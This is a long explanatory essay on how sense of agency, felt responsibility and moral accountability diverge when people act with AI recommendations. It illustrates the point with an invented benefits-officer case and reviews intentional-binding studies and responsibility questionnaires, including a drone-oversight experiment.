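# Sense of agency, felt responsibility and moral accountability in AI-assisted action

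## Three notions and a case that separates them

Sense of agency, felt responsibility and moral accountability are three ways a person can be connected to something they have done. Psychologists study the first two, mostly by experiment. The third is a subject of moral philosophy and, in part, of law. All three usually occur together in everyday action, and people use the word "responsible" for any of them. One can more easily occur without the others when a person acts with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the system does part of the work of gathering facts, weighing them and carrying out the decision.

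The discussion uses one invented case throughout. At a public agency that pays income support, an AI system reads claims and recommends refusing some of them. A benefits officer confirms or overturns each recommended refusal, and no refusal takes effect until the officer authorises it, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. One morning the officer confirms a recommended refusal with a click. The family that made the claim was entitled to the money, and it loses its income.

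The case raises three questions: whether the officer experienced the refusal as their own act, whether they feel responsible for the family's loss, and whether others may rightly hold them to account for that loss. The officer's own reports are strong evidence on the first two questions but help very little with the third, which depends on what the officer knew, could have done and owed the family.

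### Working definitions

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes two levels of it. The feeling of agency is the unreflective, background sense that an act or effect is one's own. The judgement of agency is the considered belief, usually given as a rating, that one caused or controlled an event. The two can disagree. If an action has an unexpected effect, the feeling may be missing, but a person who is alone in the room will still conclude that they must have caused it. The experience also doesn't reliably match the facts. Moore gives the example of buttons at pedestrian crossings. A survey in New York found that most of these buttons do nothing, because timers run the lights, yet few of the people who press them notice.

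Felt responsibility is an attitude toward an outcome, the sense that it is one's own to prevent, answer for or regret. The officer can feel it before clicking, as a reason to check the file again, or afterwards, as remorse. They can even feel responsible for something they know they did not cause, such as a colleague's mistake on a shared claim.

Moral accountability is a normative status that a person has when others may rightly ask them to answer for an outcome, blame them for it or sanction them. It is not a feeling, whether the person's own or an onlooker's. Ascribed blame is the responsibility that observers in fact assign, rightly or wrongly. If the local newspaper blames the officer, it ascribes blame whether or not the officer deserves it. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that moral responsibility rests on the resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes that people take towards one another.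 Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, reports that most philosophers now think Strawson conflated being responsible with being held responsible.

### The older division of responsibility

In 1967, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility". The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells his example of a sea captain who loses his ship. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard (his duty). He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship (its cause). The doctors considered him responsible for his actions (he was sane). Hart called the four senses role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility means having the mental capacities a person needs to be answerable at all.

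Writers on AI have adapted the list. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take capacity for granted in the adults they discuss and give moral responsibility a place of its own. Applied to the officer, the four senses look like this:

| Sense | Meaning | In the officer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | Checking recommended refusals is the officer's job |
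| Causal | Being a cause of the outcome | Without the click, the refusal would not have taken effect |
| Liability | Being open to legal punishment or an order to compensate | A court might order someone to compensate the family |
| Moral | Being the author of the outcome, or deserving blame for it | The family may have a fair complaint against the officer |

People easily confuse one row with another. Tognazzini imagines a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The host comes back from the kitchen and angrily asks who is responsible. "The guest's elbow" would correctly name the cause, but the host is asking who is at fault.

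The senses depend on one another. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, since blame also requires a breach of some moral duty or standard. They make causation a condition of legal liability too, though a less strict one. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same four senses to safety-critical AI systems, allows for vicarious responsibility, in which someone is answerable without having contributed causally. The usual example is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong, and the benefits agency could be in that position.

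Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts and explains how they connect. To Hart's four she adds virtue responsibility (being a conscientious person) and outcome responsibility, the backward-looking judgment that a result is attributable to someone. On her account, causation alone cannot single out the officer, because the refusal also had causes in the software, in the manager who bought it and in whoever compiled the family's records. The officer's duty to check makes it legitimate to single out the officer.

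Moral accountability belongs in the last row of the table. The sense of agency and felt responsibility belong in none of the rows, because the table classifies what is true of a person, not what the person experiences. A judgement of agency, however, is roughly a belief about one's own causal responsibility. Felt responsibility can be about any of the four kinds of responsibility: the officer may feel that checking was their job, that their click caused the outcome, that they could be sued, or that they have wronged the family, so someone who reports feeling "very responsible" may mean any of these.

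### What "actual responsibility" means

Researchers often compare how responsible people feel with how responsible they "actually" are. Actual responsibility can mean causal contribution, which is how much the person's own input affected the decision or the outcome, or it can mean moral accountability.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use "responsibility" in the causal sense. In their experiments, people classified items with the help of an automated aid, and their "actual" responsibility is the observed average share of their unique contribution to the results. The measure runs from zero, where the aid's output completely determines what the person does, to one, where the person's choice is independent of the aid. Douer and Meyer treat what participants said about their own contribution as a separate, subjective quantity.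 The paper defines these terms clearly, but a reader could mistake "actual responsibility" for the degree to which someone deserves blame.

An officer who confirms every recommendation without looking has a contribution of about zero on a measure of this kind. If the officer also feels no responsibility, that feeling matches their actual causal responsibility but falls far short of their moral responsibility, since not looking is what the family would complain of.

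Even "causal responsibility" has two readings. Porter and colleagues use a threshold, counting something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The officer's unthinking click meets this threshold because the refusal could not take effect without it. So the officer was a cause of the refusal but, in Douer and Meyer's sense, contributed nothing to it. An argument about whether the officer was "really" responsible can go on for a long time if each side uses a different reading.

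### Four variants of the case

Small changes to the facts show that none of the three notions entails another.

Suppose first that someone has falsified the family's file in a way that no check available to the officer could have revealed. The officer reads the file, agrees with the recommendation and clicks, and the screen changes at once, as expected. A voluntary movement with a prompt, predicted effect typically produces a strong feeling of agency. But the officer is not accountable for the wrongful refusal. Porter and colleagues hold that an outcome is morally a person's own only if they could reasonably have foreseen it, and this officer could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* has a parallel case, in which someone flips a switch and causes an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person clearly contributed to the explosion, but it is doubtful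 that they are to blame for it. An investigator may still ask the officer what happened, but this is a request for information about the refusal, and an honest reply gives nobody grounds for complaint against the officer.

In the second variant, the file is genuine and shows that the family is entitled, but the officer does not open it. They confirm forty refusals in ten minutes, think of them as the system's decisions, and feel nothing in particular about any of them. The officer is accountable but does not feel responsible. They had a duty to read the files, could have read them, and could foresee that some refusals would be wrong. Their lack of feeling is no excuse and, if anything, makes the complaint worse. The variant assumes that the officer had time to read. Porter and colleagues ask whether an assigned duty is practically achievable, and if the agency allowed fifteen seconds a file,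 much of the complaint would shift to the agency. A feeling of agency also does not guarantee felt responsibility, since the officer can feel that each click is their own and still not feel responsible for the family's loss.

The third variant returns to the forgery. This time the officer had a doubt and telephoned the employer named in the file, but spoke to an accomplice who confirmed the false wages. When the truth comes out months later, the officer sleeps badly, keeps going over the call, and wants to apologise to the family. This is a strong case of felt responsibility, yet the officer did more than the job required and nobody can rightly blame them. In Vincent's terms, the officer is responsible in the virtue sense, and such people may be the most likely to feel this way. The family could not cite the officer's remorse as evidence of fault. It is harder to say whether the remorse is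 still fitting, meaning that it represents its object correctly.

In the last variant, the officer never handles the claim. A month ago they set a rule that the system should refuse, without human review, any claim with a bank statement more than sixty days old. The system applies the rule to the family while the officer is at lunch. The officer does nothing at that moment, so they have no feeling of agency over the refusal. They are still accountable, because they chose the rule freely and could easily have foreseen that it would exclude families who were entitled to support but had sent an old statement. The officer may judge themselves to be the agent later, when someone shows them the log, although the delay probably makes this less likely. Moore notes that in experiments where a key press produces an effect after a variable delay, people judge their own causal role to be stronger when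 the delay is short. The officer may also feel remorse on seeing the log, and would then feel responsible for a refusal over which they had no feeling of agency.

One objection to this last variant is that the officer did experience agency a month earlier, when they wrote the rule, so perhaps accountability still rests on agency that someone felt at some point. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) gives the objection some support by treating agency over deciding as a separate level that comes before agency over acting and over outcomes. Accountability here does trace back to the earlier decision, but it depends on the choice and on what the officer could foresee, and the experience of choosing seems to add nothing. The family's complaint would be just as good if the officer had typed the rule absent-mindedly.

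### How the words get confused

The confusion is older than AI. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, credits Hart and the philosopher Joel Feinberg with showing in the 1960s that writers on responsibility were often at cross-purposes about which sense they meant, sometimes within their own work. He adds that later writers mostly carried on as before. The terminology also varies. In a footnote to an earlier article, Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, collects different authors' names for backward-looking responsibility for an outcome, including "retrospective", "historical" and "moral" responsibility. One author calls a component of it "causal responsibility".

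Experimental researchers usually measure one notion and draw a conclusion about another. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) had people press a key, after which a computer spoke a direction and a character in a simple game moved. They asked the players how far they felt that they had caused the movement, which is a judgement of agency. The paper's advice to designers, however, is about getting people to take responsibility for what computers do on their instructions. A player can agree that they caused the character to move left without having any view on who should answer for it. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) asks whether "agency and responsibility" pass together from the person who receives an order to the person who gives it. Its implicit measure is intentional binding, the shortening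 of the perceived interval between an act and its effect, which bears only on agency. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who approve or ignore an AI system's recommendations, has "moral responsibility" in its full title but acknowledges measuring only perceived responsibility.

Some authors state the assumption explicitly. The review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* describes the sense of agency, in its wider meaning, as the experience on which moral responsibility and guilt are based. *Neurostimulation and Sense of Agency* goes further, suggesting that people who do not experience agency over their actions may not be legally responsible for them. That may be right for some patients with severe disorders of agency, but the reason would be their lack of control, and the missing experience would be a sign of it. If the suggestion applied to everyone, it would also excuse the officer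 who set the rule and went to lunch.

The habit is understandable because the three notions normally coincide when someone acts alone and at once, knowing what they are doing, so the easiest to measure can stand in for the others. It is also reasonable to hypothesize that a weaker sense of agency makes people feel less responsible, and that people who feel less responsible take less care. Testing this causal claim requires measuring sense of agency and felt responsibility separately in the same people.

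## The sense of agency and what intentional binding measures

The sense of agency is hard to measure because people barely notice it. The obvious method is to ask "Did you do that?", but Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, says the question may seem bizarre when nobody else could have done it. The answer is also a judgement of agency, whereas a researcher may want to know about the background feeling. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure, intentional binding, which relies on small errors people make in judging when things happened. Psychologists have disagreed since at least 2009 about whether those errors have anything specific to do with agency. Anyone using the measure to study how an AI system affects the benefits officer would have to take a position on this.

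### Where the feeling of agency comes from

The usual starting point for explaining the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to an internal model of the limb, which predicts the sensory result of the movement. The brain then compares the prediction with the actual sensory signal. If they match, the movement went as intended and the person feels it to be their own. If they differ, the brain attributes the event to some other cause. When an officer moves the mouse and sees the cursor travel to the "confirm" button, the signals match and the officer notices nothing. If the cursor slid the other way, the officer would feel at once that something else was moving it.

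Haggard accepts that prediction matters, but notes that the comparator's output is zero when an action succeeds, and that it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. People can also experience control without moving. Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss (2013), in *The experience of agency*, discuss a study in which participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When the participants heard an instruction before each movement, they felt strong agency over it. They had most probably issued no motor command, so the comparator had no efference copy to use.

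That result fits a rival theory better. Wegner and Wheatley (1999), in *Apparent Mental Causation*, argue that people feel they have willed an act when they interpret their own thought as its cause. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. It moves. If this happened again, the onlooker would start to feel that they were somehow moving the branch. The feeling depends on three cues:

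- Priority: the thought comes shortly before the event. Wegner and Wheatley guess at a window of somewhere between 3 and 30 seconds.
- Consistency: the event matches the thought. If the onlooker thinks of the branch and something else moves, the feeling does not arise.
- Exclusivity: there is no other obvious cause, such as a passing lumberjack.

An AI recommendation mainly weakens exclusivity. The officer thinks of refusing the claim just before clicking, and the refusal matches the thought, but the word "refuse" was already on the screen and is another possible cause of the refusal.

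Synofzik and colleagues object that Wegner's theory relies on inference after the event, which is too slow because the brain has to separate self-caused sensations from all others continuously, while the movement is still going on. Crickets can distinguish the sensory effects of their own actions from outside events, though they presumably do not reason about causes.

Synofzik and colleagues conclude that each theory explains one level of the sense of agency and fails at the other. Their alternative, which Synofzik first published with colleagues in 2008, has two steps. In the first, the brain combines cues, including motor predictions and what the person sees and feels, into a feeling of agency. The 2013 version adds that the brain weights each cue by its reliability. In standard models of cue combination, a cue's weight is inversely proportional to its variance, so if vision has twice the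 variance of the motor prediction, vision gets a third of the weight and the prediction two thirds. In the second step, the person forms a judgement of agency from this feeling, background beliefs, the context and social norms.

When the officer clicks, the hand moves as planned and the screen responds, so the feeling of agency over the click should be intact. Whether the officer would also agree that "I refused this claim" depends on who they believe makes the decisions at the agency.

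### How the binding method works

*Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) introduced intentional binding with an experiment on nine people. Each participant watched a clock hand that went round once every 2.56 seconds, a technique the physiologist Benjamin Libet had used to time conscious intentions. In one baseline block, participants pressed a key whenever they liked and then reported where the hand had been when they pressed it. In another, they heard a tone and reported where the hand had been when it sounded. In the main blocks, the key press caused the tone 250 milliseconds (ms) later, and participants reported the time of one or the other.

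The binding score comes from comparing these reports. On average, participants placed a key press on its own 6 ms too late and a key press that caused a tone 21 ms too late, a shift of 15 ms towards the tone. They placed a tone on its own 15 ms too late and a tone they had caused 31 ms too early, a shift of 46 ms towards the press. The two shifts add up to 61 ms, so the 250 ms interval between press and tone seemed about a quarter shorter than it was.

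Haggard and colleagues also tested unintended movements. They used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to make the participant's hand twitch, then played the tone 250 ms later. As a further control, they applied a pulse over a different part of the brain, which made an audible click but caused no movement.

| Event before the tone | Shift of that event | Shift of the tone | Binding score |
|---|---|---|---|
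| Voluntary key press | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 61 ms |
| Involuntary twitch | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | −58 ms |
| Click without movement | 7 ms earlier | 8 ms earlier | 1 ms |

The perceived times of the involuntary twitch and the tone moved apart. Haggard and colleagues took this to mean that the brain binds an action to its effect only when the action is intentional, which is why the effect is called intentional binding.

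A second experiment, with twelve new participants, varied the delay. When the delay was constant within a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the press by 97 ms at a delay of 250 ms, 35 ms at 450 ms and 11 ms at 650 ms. When the delay varied unpredictably, the shift was 32 ms at the shortest delay and disappeared at the longer ones. The method therefore suits effects that follow within a fraction of a second. It could be used to study the link between the officer's click and the change on the screen, but is unlikely to work for the link between the click and the family's loss of income.

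Haggard describes a later experiment in which he and Moore used binding to test the theories of agency. They varied how likely a key press was to produce a tone. When a tone was likely, participants perceived the press as later even on trials where no tone came, so predicting the tone was enough to cause the shift. When a tone was less likely, they perceived the press as later only on trials where the tone sounded. A pure prediction model can't explain this second result, because the tone came after the press and still changed when people thought they had pressed.

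Many later studies replaced the clock with interval estimation, in which participants say how long the gap between action and effect lasted, or hold down a key for the same length of time. The binding score is the difference between this estimate and one from a baseline condition, such as an estimate of the gap between two tones that the participant only hears. This method is quicker and simpler, but the score depends heavily on the baseline, and most of the dispute about validity is over what the baseline should contain.

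### The case against binding as a measure of agency

Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tried to remove intention while keeping everything else the same. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them a hand and a button. In the active condition, they pressed the button themselves. In the "fake hand" condition, they kept still and watched the virtual hand press it, while a device on their real finger gave them the same touch as in the active condition. In the "no hand" condition, the button went down by itself. A tone followed each time, and participants estimated how long after the button press it came.

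Binding was equally strong in the active and fake-hand conditions, and stronger in both than when the button moved by itself. Yet in a follow-up experiment, people reported more agency when they had really pressed the button. Co-author Anil Seth explains their interpretation in *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), on his blog NeuroBanter. In their interpretation, when the brain infers that two events share a cause, it pulls their perceived times together, with or without an intention. Intentional binding would then be an ordinary case of causal binding.

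A later study did not replicate this result. In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) ran three versions of the experiment with 26 people in each, and every time they found more binding for real presses than for the fake hand. In the version closest to the original, the average estimate was 378 ms after a real press, 410 ms after a fake one and 411 ms when the button moved by itself. They could not establish why their results differed. They first guessed that participants in the original study had drifted towards average answers, but their own data did not support this, and they came to suspect the original hand-tracking equipment.

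Wiesing and Zimmermann conclude that binding depends on intention after all, but their design can't establish this. People who press a button intend to press it and also move, while people who watch a fake hand do neither, so the extra binding could come from the movement. Seth acknowledges that the fake-hand condition in the original study also lacked the bodily sensation of a moving limb.

*No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared a voluntary movement, a passive movement and an external sensory event, all made about equally predictable. Participants estimated shorter intervals after both kinds of movement than after the external event, but no shorter after voluntary movements than after passive ones. This suggests that the effect depends on moving the body and that intending the movement adds nothing to it.

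Predictability may also explain the 2002 result. Participants knew when they were about to press a key, but not when the magnetic pulse would make their hand twitch. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, raise this objection and cite a 2019 study by Kirsch and colleagues, in which the difference between voluntary and involuntary movements disappeared once both were equally predictable.

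Gutzeit and colleagues' experiments show most clearly how much the baseline matters. In the first, 40 people pressed a key, saw a symbol on the screen turn yellow a moment later, and reproduced the interval by holding down the space bar. In the baseline, they watched a symbol appear and then turn yellow without pressing a key, and reproduced that interval. They underestimated the interval by 149 ms after a key press and by 79 ms in the baseline. The difference, 70 ms, is a typical binding effect.

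The second experiment, with 40 new participants, kept the first condition but replaced the baseline. Participants now pressed a key in the baseline too, but the symbols had already been changing colour at random. The press triggered one last change, which looked as if it would have happened anyway. Participants did not feel responsible for that change, but they did feel responsible when they turned a white symbol yellow. (The question used the word "responsible", though Gutzeit and colleagues treat the answers as ratings of agency.) However, the binding effect was gone. The underestimates were 131 ms with agency and 143 ms without, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no effect" by about seven to one. The comparison was preregistered, but the Bayesian analysis was not.

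This result is also difficult to explain with the causal account, because participants saw no causal link in the new baseline, yet the interval shrank just as much. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people compress the time between any events that seem to belong together, such as the parts of a single trial.

Others suspect the scores reflect memory. In the experiment reported in *Sense of Agency: Towards Empirically Driven Measures and Understanding*, participants either moved a dot to a target or watched it move, and then estimated the time between two tones. They reported more agency when they moved the dot themselves, but neither of two binding measures showed the pattern expected if binding reflects agency. The paper considers memory processes and the way people scale their estimates as alternative explanations.

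Another problem is that binding is a group average, and many individuals do not fit it. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 participants in a pilot study, and 11 of 20 in a public dataset, had an action or outcome score in the wrong direction. Some of this must be noise. In the 2002 data, one person's judgements of a key press varied by about 60 ms from trial to trial, and there were 40 trials per condition, so a participant with a true shift of 15 ms would have a score with the wrong sign about one time in seven. The reported proportions are much higher, and noise can't explain all of the difference unless those studies had far fewer trials or much smaller true effects. In either case, we could learn very little about an individual officer from that officer's binding score.

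### Missing correlations with other measures

If several measures track the same experience, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Grünbaum and Christensen (2020), in *Measures of agency*, collect studies in which this did not happen. Two found no significant relation between binding and sensory attenuation, another indirect measure, based on people perceiving the effects of their own actions as weaker. In another study, the indirect measures did not correlate with what people said about their agency. However, at least one report did find a link between binding and judgements of agency. The two versions of binding may not agree with each other either. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a 2022 study by Siebertz and Jansen in which clock scores and interval scores were uncorrelated.

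Grünbaum and Christensen think researchers have treated four different things as one. "Sense of agency" can mean the ability to tell who caused something or the feeling of being in control, and each can concern either one's own bodily movement or an event in the outside world. The officer may have a vivid sense of moving the mouse and hardly any of refusing a claim, and a single score for "agency" would not distinguish the two.

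A missing correlation does not by itself show that binding is the faulty measure. On the two-step account, a feeling of agency and a judgement of agency can differ, so ratings and indirect measures needn't agree. *The Body Knows Better* (2025) gives an example that doesn't involve binding. Across two experiments, sixty people moved a hand and watched a virtual hand that sometimes lagged behind. Machine-learning models given only the real hand's movements detected the lag more accurately than the participants reported it. Binding scores are also noisy, and noisy measures correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing.

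But if binding can disagree with what people report and still count as a measure of the feeling of agency, this defence needs other evidence that connects binding to that feeling. Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) found such a disagreement in *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*. Their participants switched on a virtual light bulb by an active or a passive hand movement, with a delay of 200, 400 or 600 ms. In one experiment the virtual hands stayed still, and in another they moved with the participant's own. In both experiments, people reported more agency for active movements. Binding appeared only when the virtual hands moved and the delay was 200 ms. When the hands stayed still, the reverse of binding appeared at the two longer delays.

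They infer that the participants with still virtual hands had no implicit sense of agency, which follows only if binding measures it. A sceptic would read the same data as another case in which people acted, knew it and said so, but the binding score didn't reflect it. The experiment doesn't show which reading is correct. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* raises a similar question, because binding falls as people learn, even though people generally report more agency as their performance improves.

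### What the defenders can still claim

Haggard now states the claim more narrowly than in 2002. He uses "intentional binding" for the difference in temporal compression between voluntary and passive movements, which allows for other sources of compression. Causal binding therefore does not contradict his claim. The claim depends on whether any difference remains when the baseline includes a movement and the same effect.

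*Choosing, Doing, and Controlling* (Borhani, Beck and Haggard, 2017) found that both active movement and free choice increased the binding of the outcome. The experiment tested all four combinations of active or passive movement and free or instructed choice. The outcome was either painful heat or a mild electrical stimulus. The effect of choice is harder for critics to explain away, because the movement can be the same whether a person chooses or obeys. Haggard also cites a 2016 study in which binding fell when someone coerced the participant. A critic could still reply that people attend more closely to an outcome they have picked.

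Scott, Ghanem and colleagues (2022) also varied choice, along with whether the outcome was pleasant or unpleasant, in a preregistered study, *Depressive traits are associated with a reduced effect of choice*. Choice made less difference to binding in people with more depressive traits. This suggests that the effect of choice varies between people in a psychologically meaningful way, but it doesn't establish that the sense of agency is what varies. The same caution applies to Mariano and colleagues' argument from clinical research, which has typically found abnormal binding in patients with a disturbed sense of agency, such as people with schizophrenia who believe that someone else controls their movements. These patients may perceive time differently for other reasons.

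The broadest support comes from *Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, co-authored by Haggard, of 75 published clock studies. The shift of the action towards its effect was modest, and larger when researchers compared more voluntary actions with less voluntary ones. The shift of the effect towards the action was large and also depended on volition, but it depended on other factors too, including the length of the delay, which sense the effect reached and whether the effect was pleasant.

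The 75 studies in this meta-analysis do not outweigh the two by Kong and Gutzeit simply because there are more of them. If voluntary movements were more predictable than the control movements in many of the 75, pooling the results would not correct for that difference. Kong and Gutzeit, however, used interval estimates, which may not measure the same thing as the clock method. A large preregistered clock study with equally predictable active and passive movements would do more to resolve the disagreement than another review. For now, a component specific to voluntary action is plausible, and it is probably small compared with everything else that contributes to a binding score.

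### What a binding score supports

Suppose a researcher used the clock at the benefits agency. The officer decides some claims alone and confirms the AI system's recommendation on others, and each time the screen changes a quarter of a second after the click. Across many officers, binding averages 60 ms when they decide alone and 30 ms when they confirm. The researcher could say that the click and the screen change seemed less closely linked in time when the system had made a recommendation. To say that the officers' feeling of agency was weaker, the researcher would also have to show that the movement, the delay, the predictability of the screen change and the demands on attention were the same in both conditions. A recommendation that takes time to read could easily change the demands on attention. It is also doubtful whether binding reflects agency when people work with machines, since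 *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding followed agency in pairs of people but not when a person was paired with a computer.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would cover only the click and its effect on the screen. Haggard notes that in most binding studies the participant's action is the only cause of the effect, and that few experiments study simple movements that serve complex goals, such as booking a trip with a click. Confirming a refusal is also a simple movement with a complex goal, and the refusal has several causes other than the click.

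A binding score does not show whether the officer feels responsible for the family's loss, because the measure contains nothing about the family. It doesn't bear on moral accountability either. An officer who left the file unread would owe the family the same explanation whether their binding score was 60 ms or zero. Haggard sees an obvious connection between the sense of agency and legal ideas of responsibility, and he writes that legal systems often assume that people plead guilty or not guilty according to whether they experienced agency over the event. That assumption seems doubtful, since a defendant may admit the act and dispute the intent, or plead guilty on a lawyer's advice. Haggard also notes that a court can find against a defendant regardless of what they say they experienced.

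## Felt responsibility and how it is measured

An officer who says "I refused that claim" is making a judgement of agency, a belief about what they did and controlled, which can be checked against the system's log. Felt responsibility is a stance towards what happened to the family, which the officer might express by saying "that refusal is mine to answer for". It usually comes with inclinations, such as wanting to recheck the file or explain the decision to the family.

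*Validation of the Italian Sense of Agency Scale* counts feelings of responsibility as part of the sense of agency. In *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) define it more narrowly as the registration that one is the initiator of one's actions, and their questionnaire covers people's general beliefs about being in control. The narrower definition is more useful here because it keeps felt responsibility separate from the sense of agency, so researchers can test whether weakening one weakens the other.

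### Before and after the act

Felt responsibility has a forward-looking form, a sense of duty before acting, and a backward-looking form, which includes guilt, regret and readiness to explain. The philosopher Hans Jonas similarly distinguished the formal meaning of "responsibility", answering for what one has done, from its substantive meaning, having a mandate to look after something. Jonas (1981), in *The Concept of Responsibility*, adds that the two are logically connected, because someone with a mandate can expect to answer later for what they did or failed to do under it.

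Jonas's model of forward-looking responsibility is a parent with a newborn child. He thought that people have a duty to take care of things because they have the power to do so (Chernilo, 2017). The parent has this duty and feels it without needing a moral theory. The benefits officer can overturn the refusal, so they also have power over someone vulnerable and, on Jonas's view, a duty to take care of that person. But the officer sees a case number and a recommendation, and nothing in human nature guarantees that they will feel the duty.

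MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* applies Jonas's idea of a "sense of responsibility" to users of AI, meaning that they think ahead about the purpose and possible consequences of their actions. It describes a study of self-driving cars in which respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when operating one. Yet their sense of agency did not significantly affect their intention to take back control in an emergency, and the more they trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to be able to take over. People can evidently accept responsibility on a questionnaire without preparing to act on it.

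The backward-looking form also combines several things: regret, guilt, agent-regret and readiness to explain. Someone who regrets an outcome wishes it had gone otherwise, while someone who feels guilty thinks they did wrong. Agent-regret is the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for the regret a person feels about a harm they caused, possibly through no fault of their own. A person can be ready to explain a decision without having any of these feelings. For example, an officer may be willing to explain a refusal they still think was correct.

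Researchers usually ask about responsibility after something has happened, so they mostly measure the backward-looking form. The forward-looking form may go with it, since people who expect to feel guilty have a reason to be careful. But an officer could be careless before an incident and still be distraught about it later, and a questionnaire given afterwards would not detect the carelessness.

### What the questions ask

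Researchers usually measure felt responsibility by asking people to rate a statement or answer a question, and they use many different wordings. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reported illegal online content with the help of an AI system. They rated separately whether they had felt in control of their decisions, felt responsible for the outcomes, and just been following the AI's suggestions, so someone could agree with all three.

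*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* also measures contribution separately from responsibility. Participants were told to destroy coffee beans, dead bugs and live bugs, and they rated how much they had actively contributed and how responsible they felt. The 34 who complied rated their contribution as higher for the live bugs than for the beans or the dead bugs. The moral weight of the act may have affected a rating meant to measure only contribution. If so, asking about contribution instead of responsibility doesn't fully keep moral judgment out of the ratings.

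Guilt and responsibility need separate questions, because a person may feel guiltier over a large harm than a small one while thinking their share of the responsibility is the same. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* used a game in which up to four people could harm another player by making a wrong estimate. Participants rated their guilt and shame for 16 combinations of harm and responsibility. Separately, they rated how responsible they were for the harm when one, two, three or four people had been wrong.

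Other researchers combine different questions into one measure. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) measures responsibility attribution with three questions: whom the outcome mainly depended on, who was most responsible for it, and who should take most of the punishment. Participants answered each on a slider between themselves and their AI or human teammate. A slider like this also forces people to divide responsibility. An officer who thinks that they and the software's developer are both fully responsible can only put the marker in the middle, as would someone who blamed neither.

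The case of the officer who telephoned to check the forged file shows how much wording matters. The table gives answers this officer might honestly give about the same refusal. Some of the wordings come from *Don't blame me*, a study in which people oversaw a drone and an AI system limited most participants' choice of actions.

| Question to the officer | Similar wording in | A likely honest answer |
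|---|---|---|
| Did you feel in control of your decision? | *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* | Yes, they read the file and decided |
| Did you cause the family's loss? | *Don't blame me* | Partly, since the refusal needed their click |
| Could you have prevented it? | *Don't blame me* | Not by any check available to them |
| Were you responsible for it? | *Don't blame me* | It depends how they understand the word |
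| Should you be punished for it? | *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* | No |
| How guilty do you feel? | *Human neurocomputational mechanisms* | Very |

The question with the word "responsible" is the hardest to interpret. Adding "morally" would help a little, but an officer might still think the question is about blame when the researcher meant a sense of duty. Asking several of these questions and reporting the answers separately would be better.

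### The drone experiment

*Don't blame me* reports an experiment on what happens to these ratings when an AI system narrows a person's options. The researchers analysed data from 274 participants recruited online. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying by itself, along with readings such as its battery level and the wind speed. Near the end of each video, the drone got into trouble and a signal sounded. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

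The screen always showed six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. One group could select any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI system greyed out some as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the first nine trials, the system never removed the action that would save the drone. The wrong actions that stayed selectable in the two-action and four-action groups were tempting ones, which people had picked most often in a previous study, according to *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report of the same experiment.

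The researchers wanted to ask how responsible people felt for a drone crash, but this design made crashes very rare in the one-action group because the only selectable action was always the right one. They therefore made every action in the tenth trial lead to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated a list of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

People who had only one selectable action felt markedly less responsible for the crash than each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four or six actions. The one-action group made the fastest and most accurate decisions in the first nine trials, though its accuracy is unsurprising because the AI system had removed every wrong answer.

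The number of actions accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's (ranked) answers for responsibility, 21% for causation and 7% for knowledge. These figures come from dividing the test statistic the paper reports for each rating by the sample size minus one. The same people answered all three questions about the same crash, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the question.

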